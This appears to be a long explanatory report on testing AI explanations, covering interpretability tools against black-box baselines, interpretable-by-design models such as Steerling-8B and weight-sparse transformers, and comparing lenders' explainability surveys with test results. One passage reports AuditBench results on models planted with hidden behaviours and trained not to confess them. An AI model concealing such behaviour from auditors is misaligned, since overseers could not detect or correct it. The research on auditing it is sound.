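Without a black-box baseline, an internal tool can look more useful than it is. A study that tested relevance patching only on the models with faithful explanations could report 79.4% accuracy, 6.4 points more than with the ten cases alone. But asking those models for a reason gave 81.8%, so a user who could ask would not have needed the internal tool.

Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. An internal method may seem to reveal something hidden when it only recovers what the right question would have revealed. They also prove a limit on how much such a method can help:

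maximum gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is how much information the method's output adds about the model's decision once the investigator has the ten cases, any explanation and the new case to predict. If *I* is .02 in natural-logarithm units, accuracy can rise by at most √.01 = .10, or 10 percentage points. If the output adds no information, *I* is zero and accuracy cannot rise.

The choice of baseline also affects how good the gradient methods appear. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten cases. It used no information from inside the model, but it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. Gradients did worse than this program in the last two groups, and relevance patching beat it by only 0.2 points in the group with unfaithful explanations. However, the program was built with the knowledge that the rule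 was a decision tree, which nobody would have about an ordinary model.

Accuracy also fell as the rules became more complicated. Among models with no explanation training, relevance patching scored 96.6% when the rule used one fact and 60.8% when it used four. The trees answered yes in 40% to 60% of cases, so always choosing the more common answer could have scored up to 60%.

However, accuracy understates what relevance patching revealed. Zhong and colleagues also scored whether the investigator named the right facts, using F1, a measure that penalises both missing facts and extra ones:

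F1 = 2 × correct facts named / (facts named + facts in the rule)

If the rule uses debt and postcode and the investigator names debt and income, F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = .50. In the group without explanation training, relevance patching raised F1 from .62 to .78 on average. With four facts in the rule, it raised F1 from .34 to .57. Investigators often knew which facts mattered but not the exact values at which the decision changed. The bank could still use relevance patching to find out that the postcode matters and then test different postcodes.

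The researchers also examined why the other internal methods failed. For 80 of the car models, they measured how much of the variation in a method's scores depended on which fact it was scoring, and how much more depended on whether that fact was part of the rule. With relevance patching, which fact was scored explained 3.4% of the variation, and whether it was in the rule explained another 55.5%. With the logit lens, the figures were 46.8% and 2.3%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read about the car's colour, for example, and showed very little about whether colour affected the decision.

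More effort produced only small improvements. An AI agent spent about 25 hours and roughly $600 trying 78 versions of the investigator. Its best version was one or two points more accurate than relevance patching, though the gain in F1 was larger.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model have an answer to check explanations against, but the planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that develops on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activity. A behaviour that emerges gradually in ordinary training could be spread more widely through the model and so harder to find. The decision trees in Pando are even more artificial, because they use a few clearly labelled facts and exact cut-offs.

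Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes their negative results more informative, because a method that can't find a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to find a complicated one in a large model. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since the artificial setting might cause the failure. The autoencoders in Pando, for example, came from a ready-made set for Gemma 2 and may have had no feature for a rule that the researchers trained into the model later. An autoencoder trained on the altered model might do better, though the gradient methods worked without any such preparation.

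AuditBench provides direct evidence that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects the results. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents and mildly trained not to confess. With models trained on conversations and strongly trained not to confess, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of these models best resembles a future system with a real hidden behaviour, and recommend testing tools on many types of model.

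Tests that insert hints have the same limitation, because few real loan applications contain a note about what a professor or manager expects. Young, discussing work by Arcuschin and colleagues, notes that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints, but the rate found with inserted hints doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

The bank can make a planted test more realistic by using copies of its own lending network and planting an influence it has reason to worry about. It could train some copies to rely heavily on the postcode and others to rely on the applicant's age, then retrain a third group on ordinary loan data without a planted rule. An auditor who doesn't know which copies are which would examine them all, with and without the explanation software. If the software reports reliance on the postcode in the third group as well as the first, the bank should check whether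 its ordinary data had already taught the network to use postcodes. Only if it hadn't should the bank count the reports in the third group as false alarms.

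## Judging whether a system was designed to be understood

Instead of continuing to test explanations of its network, the hypothetical bank may shop for a new lending system. One vendor claims in its brochure that "explainability was built in from the start". Testing the finished product isn't enough to check this claim, because it is about what the developers decided before the system existed. Good explanations could come from software that the vendor added a week before launch, or the system could be hard to read even though its designers meant it to be readable.

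Checklists may not cover this history. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment checklist from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, has only two questions under explainability. One is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The other is whether the organisation continuously surveys users on whether they understand the decisions. A bank could answer yes to both by adding explanations to a ten-year-old model and regularly surveying its users.

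Some of the list's traceability questions come closer, such as "Can you trace back which AI model or rules led to the decision(s)". But the bank could trace a refusal to version 3.2 of its network and still not know the reason. The expert group accept that explaining an output is "not always possible", and say that black boxes may need other measures, such as traceability and auditability. An organisation can therefore complete this part of the list without having considered a simpler model. The online version charts how well a system meets each requirement, but Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* warns that the results are based on the organisation's own assessment and don't guarantee compliance.

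### What "built in from the start" could mean

A vendor who says a system was designed to be understood may mean that someone wrote a requirement before development began. A requirement such as "The system must be explainable" is weak evidence because it is too vague for any system to fail. A better requirement includes a deadline and a pass mark, as in "Before launch, eight out of ten loan officers must correctly predict at least 15 of 20 of the system's decisions after an hour's training."

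Existing standards can supply the wording. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the levels that the IEEE P7001 standard sets for end users. At level 1, users get general information about how the system works. At level 3 they can ask "why?" about a specific case, and at level 4 they can also ask "what if?" A requirement of "level 4 for refused applicants" is clear, but a system could answer every question and still give false reasons. The paper's proposed scoresheet also covers how reliable the explanations are and what the developers did to make them reliable. Developers can use it to specify a system, and buyers to assess one. If the vendor filled one in before development, the bank can fill in another for the finished product and compare the two.

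The vendor may instead mean that it chose a readable type of model. The best evidence is a record of the alternatives it rejected, which a vendor that tried only one model won't have. Suppose the vendor tested a neural network and a points table on 10,000 past loans, and the network classified 9,100 correctly and the table 9,020. A dated note accepting the 80 extra errors in return for a model that staff can read would show that explainability affected the design. If the two had been equally accurate, the bank would get a readable model without losing accuracy, but the choice would be weaker evidence of the vendor's priorities.

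Another possibility is that the developers kept good records. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists information that organisations may need in order to explain decisions and maintain an audit trail, starting with what the system is for and who will receive its decisions. It lets each organisation decide how much to document, depending on the risk. These records help an auditor, but a vendor can keep perfect records of a model that people can't understand.

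An explanation screen in the first mock-up is some evidence that a system was designed to be understood, but such a screen can still display post-hoc attributions for a black box. The evidence is stronger if the vendor tested the screen on users before launch and changed it as a result. If six out of ten loan officers misread the screen in March and the vendor launched it unchanged in April, the test had no effect on the design.

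| Question for the vendor | Document to request | Test the bank can run |
|---|---|---|
| What did users have to be able to understand before launch? | A requirement with a pass mark, dated before development | Repeat the vendor's test with the bank's own staff |
| Which simpler models did you reject, and why? | A comparison on the same data, including accuracy | Train a points table on the bank's loans and compare it with the product |
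| Can you reconstruct an old decision? | Logs of inputs, outputs and model versions | Pick ten past decisions at random and rerun them |
| What did you change after users tried the explanations? | Test results, with the design before and after | Alter the inputs that the screen gives as reasons and check whether the estimate moves |

Anyone can change the date on a cover page, so the bank should ask for the version history. If the documents are in order but the product fails the tests, the vendor probably tried to build an explainable system and didn't succeed.

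### Points tables and rule lists

An additive model calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up:

score = base + *f*₁(debt) + *f*₂(income) + *f*₃(years in the job)

Each *f* can be shown as a curve on a chart or a row in a points table. Suppose an applicant starts with 50 points, loses 20 for debt, gains 10 for income and loses 5 for a short time in the job. The model calculates the score by adding these same contributions, which gives 35, and the bank approves applicants with 40 or more.

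To test such a model, the bank can recalculate a sample of past decisions by hand. Any mismatch means the software does something the table leaves out. The bank should also check that each input is understandable. If one row is a "risk index" bought from another company, the model still depends on a calculation hidden from the bank.

A rule list is a series of rules in which the first one that applies decides the case. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin used one to support her argument that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. The list predicted that a defendant would be arrested again within two years if any of these applied:

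- a man aged 18 to 20
- someone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The interpretable model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that some US courts use. Rudin argued that it is common for interpretable models to match black boxes when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised inputs. She also pointed out that a post-hoc explanation can't match a black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box.

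Even a short rule list can mislead readers. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with debts over £20,000, then refuses anyone with less than a year in the job and an income under £25,000, and approves everyone else. A new employee who earns £22,000 and owes £30,000 is refused because of the debt. Paying it off wouldn't help, because the second rule would then apply. The bank should therefore test whether readers can say what would change a decision, as well as which rule produced it.

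### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A points table can't easily handle thousands of transactions from an applicant's bank statements. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a readable stage between the data and the prediction. One part estimates concepts that people have named, such as "regular salary" or "missed payments", and another part makes the prediction from those estimates alone. Developers need training examples labeled with the concepts as well as the outcome.

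The main weakness is leakage, in which a concept's number carries information that its name doesn't cover. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives as an example a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. Changing the number affects the output as expected, so the explanation could pass a faithfulness test even though its label is incomplete.

Suppose the bank's model gives "regular salary" a value of .71 for applicants from one postcode and .74 for those from another, although all of them have regular salaries. The second part of the model can learn to treat .71 and .74 differently. The postcode would then affect decisions through a value labelled "regular salary".

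To check for leakage, the analysts can retrain and test the second part on correct yes-or-no answers, which have no decimals to carry extra information. If accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, the original model was using extra information in the decimals. That could be harmless, since .71 might reflect real doubt about whether payments were a salary. The analysts should therefore also try to predict applicants' postcodes, first from the model's estimates and then from the correct answers. If the estimates predict postcodes much better, the concepts are probably leaking.

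### A language model sold as interpretable

In February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model of the same name with 8 billion weights. The company called it the first interpretable model that could trace any part of its output to the prompt, to concepts people can understand and to its training data. In June, Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* (2026) advertised a product based on the model as "the first inherently interpretable AI platform". In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) described Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that was interpretable by design.

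Just before Steerling-8B chooses its next word, its internal activity splits into three parts. One part comes from about 33,700 labelled concepts, another from about 100,000 concepts that the model formed itself and nobody labelled, and the last is a remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible word is the sum of three contributions:

score = *K* + *U* + *R*

where *K* comes from the labelled concepts, *U* from the unlabelled ones and *R* from the remainder. Guide Labs stress that this breakdown is exact. But the remainder is simply whatever is left after subtracting the concepts, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. What matters is how large each contribution is and whether the labels fit.

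The technical paper reports that concepts account for .876 of the contributions on average, using the formula

concept contribution = (|*K*| + |*U*|) / (|*K*| + |*U*| + |*R*|)

The formula counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. If *K*, *U* and *R* were 1, 6 and 1, the result would be 7/8 = .875, although the labelled concepts contribute only 1/8. It also ignores signs. If *K* and *U* were +5 and −5 and *R* were +1, the result would be 10/11 = .91, although the concepts cancel out and the whole score comes from the remainder.

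Guide Labs also removed the remainder and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence because it tests the model without the remainder. A buyer should ask for the same test with the unlabelled concepts removed.

The developers tested some of the labels by showing nine people lists of words typical of 100 concepts. The participants recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated how well different labels fitted the words. The concept library's labels, written by a language model, averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other participants and 2.72 for labels borrowed from similar-sounding concepts. This suggests the library's labels are mostly sensible, but the words came from training text, so the study doesn't show that Steerling-8B uses each concept as its label suggests.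 A language model also rated how well labels matched the words that each concept promotes inside Steerling-8B, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

Leakage is possible here too. To limit it, the developers replaced the model's concept estimates with the training labels at first, but did so less often as training went on.

The paper's claims are more modest than the marketing. According to the announcement, users can trace the training data that "drove the output". According to the paper, the tool retrieves training passages similar to the output, but similarity doesn't show that those passages caused it. The developers also write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

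Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Those models differ from it in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the interpretable design affects its score. The developers also trained smaller models with and without the concept stage, and found that the stage only slightly changed how performance improved with computing power.

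### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Concept bottlenecks leave most of a network's wiring unreadable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify the wiring itself in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

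The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well enough. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from an ordinary model with similar overall performance. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and a later component copied that information to the end of the text.

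Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is more convincing evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than its small size is, because someone who had misread the circuit probably would not have predicted the mistake.

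Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train special models is a downside, but that the researchers accept it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

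In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but some of these circuits didn't describe what the model did. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The names in the prompts used to find circuits always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

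Drori blames the method used to find circuits, not sparse training. Drori also replaced activity outside the circuit with zeros. The OpenAI researchers used averages instead, which may give more faithful circuits.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights, so they did not have to choose tasks. A language model wrote a short program describing when a weight matters. They then removed the weight and restored it only where the description applied. The description passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They repeated the test on ten samples of new text.

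| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparse training made weights about six times as likely to have a reliable description, but 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still had no such description. Some of these weights may have a simple role that the programs couldn't express, since the programs referred only to nearby words and symbols. Describing when a weight matters also doesn't explain what it does.

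### Whether people understand readable models

Rudin's argument is strongest on faithfulness, because a points table shows the exact calculation the model performs. But people can still misunderstand the table. In 2022, Bell and colleagues tested how well people understood models in two real policy settings. They measured whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input, and also asked them how well they understood the model.

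Black-box models could be as explainable to people as simple ones. Bell and colleagues suggest that simple models may be harder to understand than researchers assume, and that extra information about a model can confuse people and lower their scores. They also found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. This finding supports Rudin's view that organisations needn't give up accuracy to get a readable model, but it doesn't support the assumption that people will understand that model better than a black-box one.

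Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, kept the model the same and changed only how they displayed it. The bank could do this with a model that considers whether an applicant has low debt, a stable job and no missed payments. One display lists the combinations that lead to approval:

- low debt and a stable job
- low debt and no missed payments
- a stable job and no missed payments

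The other display gives one point for each condition and approves anyone with at least two. Both always produce the same decision.

In the experiment, people relied more on the model when they saw it as a score, but they made more serious errors than people who saw the combinations. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using fractions, people behaved much as they did with the combinations. In the bank's example, the conditions could be worth 1.1, 0.9 and 1.05 points, with a pass mark of 1.9, without changing any decision. A simple score may encourage people to accept a recommendation without thinking. No audit of the model could have detected this effect, because the models were logically identical.

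Despite these experiments, there is still a case for readable models. An auditor can see at once whether a points table uses postcode, whereas the bank's analysts had to alter applications to discover that their network did. Users can misunderstand a post-hoc explanation as easily as a points table, and the explanation may also be wrong. If a points table is nearly as accurate as the network on the bank's own loans, the bank should prefer it. Before signing a contract, it should have loan officers try at least two layouts on past applications, including some that the model got wrong.

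## Comparing survey scores with test results across an organisation

The hypothetical bank learns about one system by trying two layouts on loan officers. A survey score covers all the bank's systems and costs much less to collect, but it is useful only if lenders with high scores also have explanations that pass tests.

None of the organisational surveys described so far can show whether survey scores match test results. Fifth Quadrant and BCG compared managers' answers with other answers from the same managers, as in the "confidence-implementation gap", and ASIC read lenders' files but did not test individual models. Researchers would have to survey many lenders, test a sample of each one's systems, and see whether lenders with higher survey scores also get better test results.

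### Survey first, then test

Managers should answer the survey before anyone tests their systems, because bad results would change their answers. The testers shouldn't see the survey answers. Two managers at each lender should respond separately, so researchers can measure how closely their answers agree.

The World Management Survey, a research project that has scored more than 13,000 firms, uses a method that discourages flattering answers. *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) describes how trained interviewers phone middle managers and ask open questions that don't hint at a good answer. The interviewers, who usually know nothing about the firm beforehand, score each topic from 1 to 5. A supervisor listens to many of the calls and scores them separately. An interviewer studying explainability could ask "What did you send the last applicant you refused?" instead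 of "Do you explain your decisions?"

These interviews typically cost $300 to $500 each. Researchers could send every lender the ordinary questionnaire and interview only some of them to find out how much less accurate the questionnaire is.

Next, the researchers need a list of each lender's systems, sorted by how much harm a bad decision could do. They should choose which systems to test, at random within each group. Suppose ten of the bank's 40 systems affect customers:

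| What the system can do | Systems | Tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse someone a loan or an account | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Affect customers in smaller ways | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Each system has to pass two tests. In the first, the researchers alter the inputs named in its explanations and check whether the output changes more than when they alter other inputs. In the second, users who have seen the explanations predict the system's decisions on new cases, and the researchers compare their accuracy with that of a control group that saw none. If the researchers averaged the two scores instead of requiring a pass on both, a faithful explanation that nobody understood could get the same result as one that was mediocre on each.

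Three of the seven tested systems passed, or 43%. But the researchers tested only half of the second group, where two passes out of three suggest about four out of six. The estimate for all ten systems is therefore five passes, or 50%. If a system that can refuse a loan counts three times as much as the others, the score is

(3 × 1 + 4) / (3 × 4 + 6) = 7/18 = 39%

The weights are a judgement, so the researchers should fix them before they see any results.

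The bank might have truthfully reported in the survey that it explains 80% of these systems, since an explanation can exist and still fail both tests. The survey could be useful even if the two percentages differ, because it could still rank lenders correctly. The correlation between survey and test scores would show whether it does.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

A positive correlation isn't enough, however, because well-run lenders may do everything better than others. A survey about their canteens might then also correlate with the explainability tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

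Suppose researchers measure explainability and fairness at 200 lenders, each by survey and by test. The fairness test checks whether men and women with the same finances get the same decisions. Four measures give six correlations, and the table has two possible sets of results:

| Measures compared | Survey measures each subject | Survey measures general confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability survey and explainability test | .32 | .12 |
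| Fairness survey and fairness test | .30 | .10 |
| Explainability survey and fairness survey | .25 | .60 |
| Explainability test and fairness test | .15 | .15 |
| Explainability survey and fairness test | .08 | .11 |
| Fairness survey and explainability test | .10 | .12 |

Researchers usually arrange these numbers as a triangular matrix, with the reliability of each measure on the diagonal. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

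- Two measures of the same subject should have a correlation clearly above zero (the first two rows).
- That correlation should be higher than those between measures that differ in both subject and method (the last two rows).
- It should also be higher than those between measures that share only a method (the two middle rows).
- The subjects should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever method researchers use. Checking this takes at least three subjects, so the study would need to add one, such as privacy.

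The results in the middle column meet the first three criteria. In the right-hand column, the fairness survey predicts the explainability test as well as the explainability survey does, and the two surveys correlate at .60. The two tests correlate at only .15, which is too weak for the surveys to correlate mainly because lenders that explain their decisions well are also fairer. The surveys therefore mostly share an influence that doesn't affect the tests, such as a manager's general confidence or a habit of agreeing with statements. The researchers could check whether this influence comes from the individual manager by having different managers answer the two surveys. A drop in the correlation from .60 to about .15 would show that it does.

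Campbell and Fiske found that this problem was common. In one study they describe, military officers and their subordinates rated 11 aspects of the officers' leadership. The two groups' ratings of the same aspect agreed with each other better than with ratings of different aspects in only one case, and the correlation there was just .29.

A strong common factor isn't always a fault. Scur and colleagues report that one factor, which they interpret as good management, explains most of the variation in the World Management Survey's 18 manufacturing questions. Firms with higher scores also perform better, which supports that interpretation. An explainability survey with a similar factor could be a good measure of management, but it should then be labelled as a management survey.

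### How unreliability shrinks a correlation

Inconsistent measures make a real relationship look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of survey × reliability of test)

The true correlation is what the researchers would find if both measures were perfectly consistent. If it is .50, the survey's reliability is .70 and the test's is .60, they should expect

.50 × √(.70 × .60) = .50 × .648 = .32

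The .32 in the table could therefore reflect a true correlation of .50.

For this calculation, the survey's reliability should be the correlation between the scores of two managers at the same lender. Cronbach's alpha measures only how consistent the answers are within each manager's survey, so it can be .90 even if the two managers' scores correlate at .45.

The test's reliability depends partly on how many systems the researchers test. Suppose the results for any two systems at the same lender correlate at .33. The formula for Cronbach's alpha works here too, with systems in place of questions. Testing three systems gives

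3 × .33 / (1 + 2 × .33) = .60

and testing eight gives .80.

The correction can also show that unreliability isn't the main reason two measures disagree. In another study that Campbell and Fiske describe, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The two measures of courtesy correlated at .13, but the test's reliability was only .28, compared with .82 for the ratings. The corrected correlation is .13 / √(.82 × .28) = .27. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, or .91 after correction, so the courtesy ratings were still much more closely related to the honesty ratings than to the courtesy test.

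*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes a version of Campbell and Fiske's method that uses correlations between underlying factors, each estimated from several items. More complex statistical models already existed, but they often fail to produce a stable solution, and researchers disagree about how to specify them.

### How many organisations, and which ones

Each lender provides only one survey score and one test score, so the study needs many lenders. If the observed correlation between the two scores is .32, the 95% confidence interval is −.05 to .61 with 30 lenders, .13 to .49 with 100, and .23 to .41 with 400. With 30 lenders, researchers couldn't tell whether the survey was useless or very good at predicting test results.

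Even a study of 100 lenders would be large. Testing five systems at each lender, with 20 users per system who see explanations and 20 who don't, would require 20,000 people if nobody took part twice.

Even a large sample can mislead if the lenders who volunteer are unrepresentative. If only confident lenders agree to the tests, for example, their survey scores might vary half as much as those of all lenders. That narrower range would typically reduce a correlation of .32 to about .17.

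Selection can also create a correlation among participants that doesn't exist among lenders as a whole. For example, half of all lenders might be confident and half might have good explanations, with no relationship between the two. If those with neither refuse to take part, every unconfident lender left in the study has good explanations, but only half of the confident ones do. The correlation among participants is then −.50, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that confident lenders in general are less likely to have good explanations.

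To limit this problem, the researchers could survey everyone first, then invite lenders with low, middle and high scores to the tests, and publish how many in each group refused. A regulator could also require participation. Scur and colleagues report that their voluntary interviews usually get a 40 to 50% response rate, while a mandatory US census survey on similar topics reached 85%.

### What Singapore's AI Verify tests

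Under the AI Verify framework, which two Singapore government agencies launched in 2022, a company answers "Yes", "No" or "N/A" to a list of process checks and keeps documents as evidence. A software toolkit also tests the company's model. Three of the framework's 11 principles (explainability, fairness and robustness) have both process checks and technical tests, which is close to the layout Campbell and Fiske recommend.

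AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers explainability thinly, with one process check compared with 15 for transparency. According to the *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, a company that chooses a less explainable model should document its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs, and use explanation techniques as part of continuous improvement. The technical test analyses how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. It applies to traditional AI but not to generative models.

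AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists three methods for this analysis, all for tabular data: SHAP, partial dependence and accumulated local effects. Partial dependence sets one input to the same value for every case, averages the predictions and repeats this for other values. Accumulated local effects adds up how the predictions change as an input moves in small steps.

All three methods produce explanations, but they don't test whether an explanation is faithful or whether anyone understands it. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is a mock report on an invented company's credit-risk model. The company fails the explainability check because it hasn't shown a preference for explainable models. The technical test is a bar chart ranking eight inputs by their SHAP values. The model is a logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum, so the company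 may have failed the check even though its staff could understand the model.

The report lists all three of its technical tests as "successfully run", but this only means the software finished. The robustness test scores the model's accuracy, which fell from 50% to 26% on altered data. The explainability chart has no such score, so researchers couldn't correlate it with the process check. For that comparison, they would have to add a faithfulness test and a prediction task for users.

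### Self-assessment in cybersecurity and management

For *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy*, the Audit Office of New South Wales compared agencies' cybersecurity self-assessments with evidence from staff interviews, policies and technical settings. iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds* reports that all nine agencies had overstated their maturity on at least one of 20 mandatory requirements. Seven couldn't provide evidence for their ratings on the Essential Eight, a set of basic security controls.

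These figures show that overstatement was common but not how large it was, because an agency that slightly exaggerated one requirement counts the same as one that exaggerated all 20. The audit cost A$237,000, or about A$26,000 per agency. At that rate, checking 100 lenders would cost about A$2.6 million, not including any tests with users.

The UK government also used to rely on departments' own assessments of their cybersecurity. According to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), officials used this "limited and subjective" data to estimate that 25% of government organisations met minimum standards in 2022. Under a new scheme, 35 departments assessed 72 critical systems, and independent reviewers checked 58 of them. The reviewers found significant gaps, but the audit office does not compare their ratings with the departments' own.

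The scheme also has a sampling problem. As the National Audit Office explains, departments choose which critical systems to assess, and the scheme excludes outdated "legacy" systems. Departments had at least 228 legacy systems and rated 63 of them as high risk.

Reported scores and confidence can move in opposite directions. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) describes a survey of US defence contractors, commissioned by the security company CyberSheath. The contractors' average self-reported score rose from 33 to 51 out of 110 in a year, while their confidence in its accuracy fell. Perhaps contractors who learned more about the requirements fixed some problems and noticed others.

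The most direct comparison comes from the World Management Survey, whose interviewers asked managers to rate how well managed their own firms were. Government Executive's *Wanted* (2017) quotes the researchers as finding "zero correlation between perceived management quality and actual quality", whether they measured quality by the interviewers' scores or by the firm's performance. Unreliability alone can't explain this result. Even if the managers' ratings had a reliability of only .40 and the interviewers' scores .80, a true correlation of .50 would produce an observed correlation of about .28.

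Explainability surveys may be more or less informative than the managers' ratings. The managers gave a single overall rating, while a checklist asks about specific practices and is probably more accurate. However, an auditor can look up whether an agency has installed its security updates, while no comparable standard exists for whether a refusal letter explains enough, so managers have more room to overrate their explanations without being dishonest. Both fields give good reason to check self-assessments, but neither gives a number that the bank could subtract from its own survey score.

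### When the survey and the tests disagree

If a lender has a high survey score and low test scores, the researchers should first check that both concern the same systems. They should also rule out a faulty test, such as one that deleted an input the model could infer from another input. If the low result holds up, the lender should base what it says about its explanations on that result. The high survey score is still useful as evidence that managers don't know about the problem, and they are unlikely to fix it until someone shows them the test results.

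If the survey score is low but the test scores are high, the manager who answered the survey may be strict, or may not know what the data scientists have built. A second respondent would help show which is true. The researchers should also check whether the test was too easy. If the control group did much worse, the explanations probably work, and the lender should make sure that its staff know about them.

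When the tests conflict, the researchers should report their results separately. If the bank's explanations are faithful but users can't predict the model's decisions, the bank needs to rewrite the explanations, perhaps with fewer inputs or with the values at which a decision changes. If users predict well but the explanations are unfaithful, the users may have learned from the examples instead, and the bank still has to correct the reasons it gives. If two faithfulness tests disagree, the bank should follow the one it chose in advance to match how people will use the explanation.
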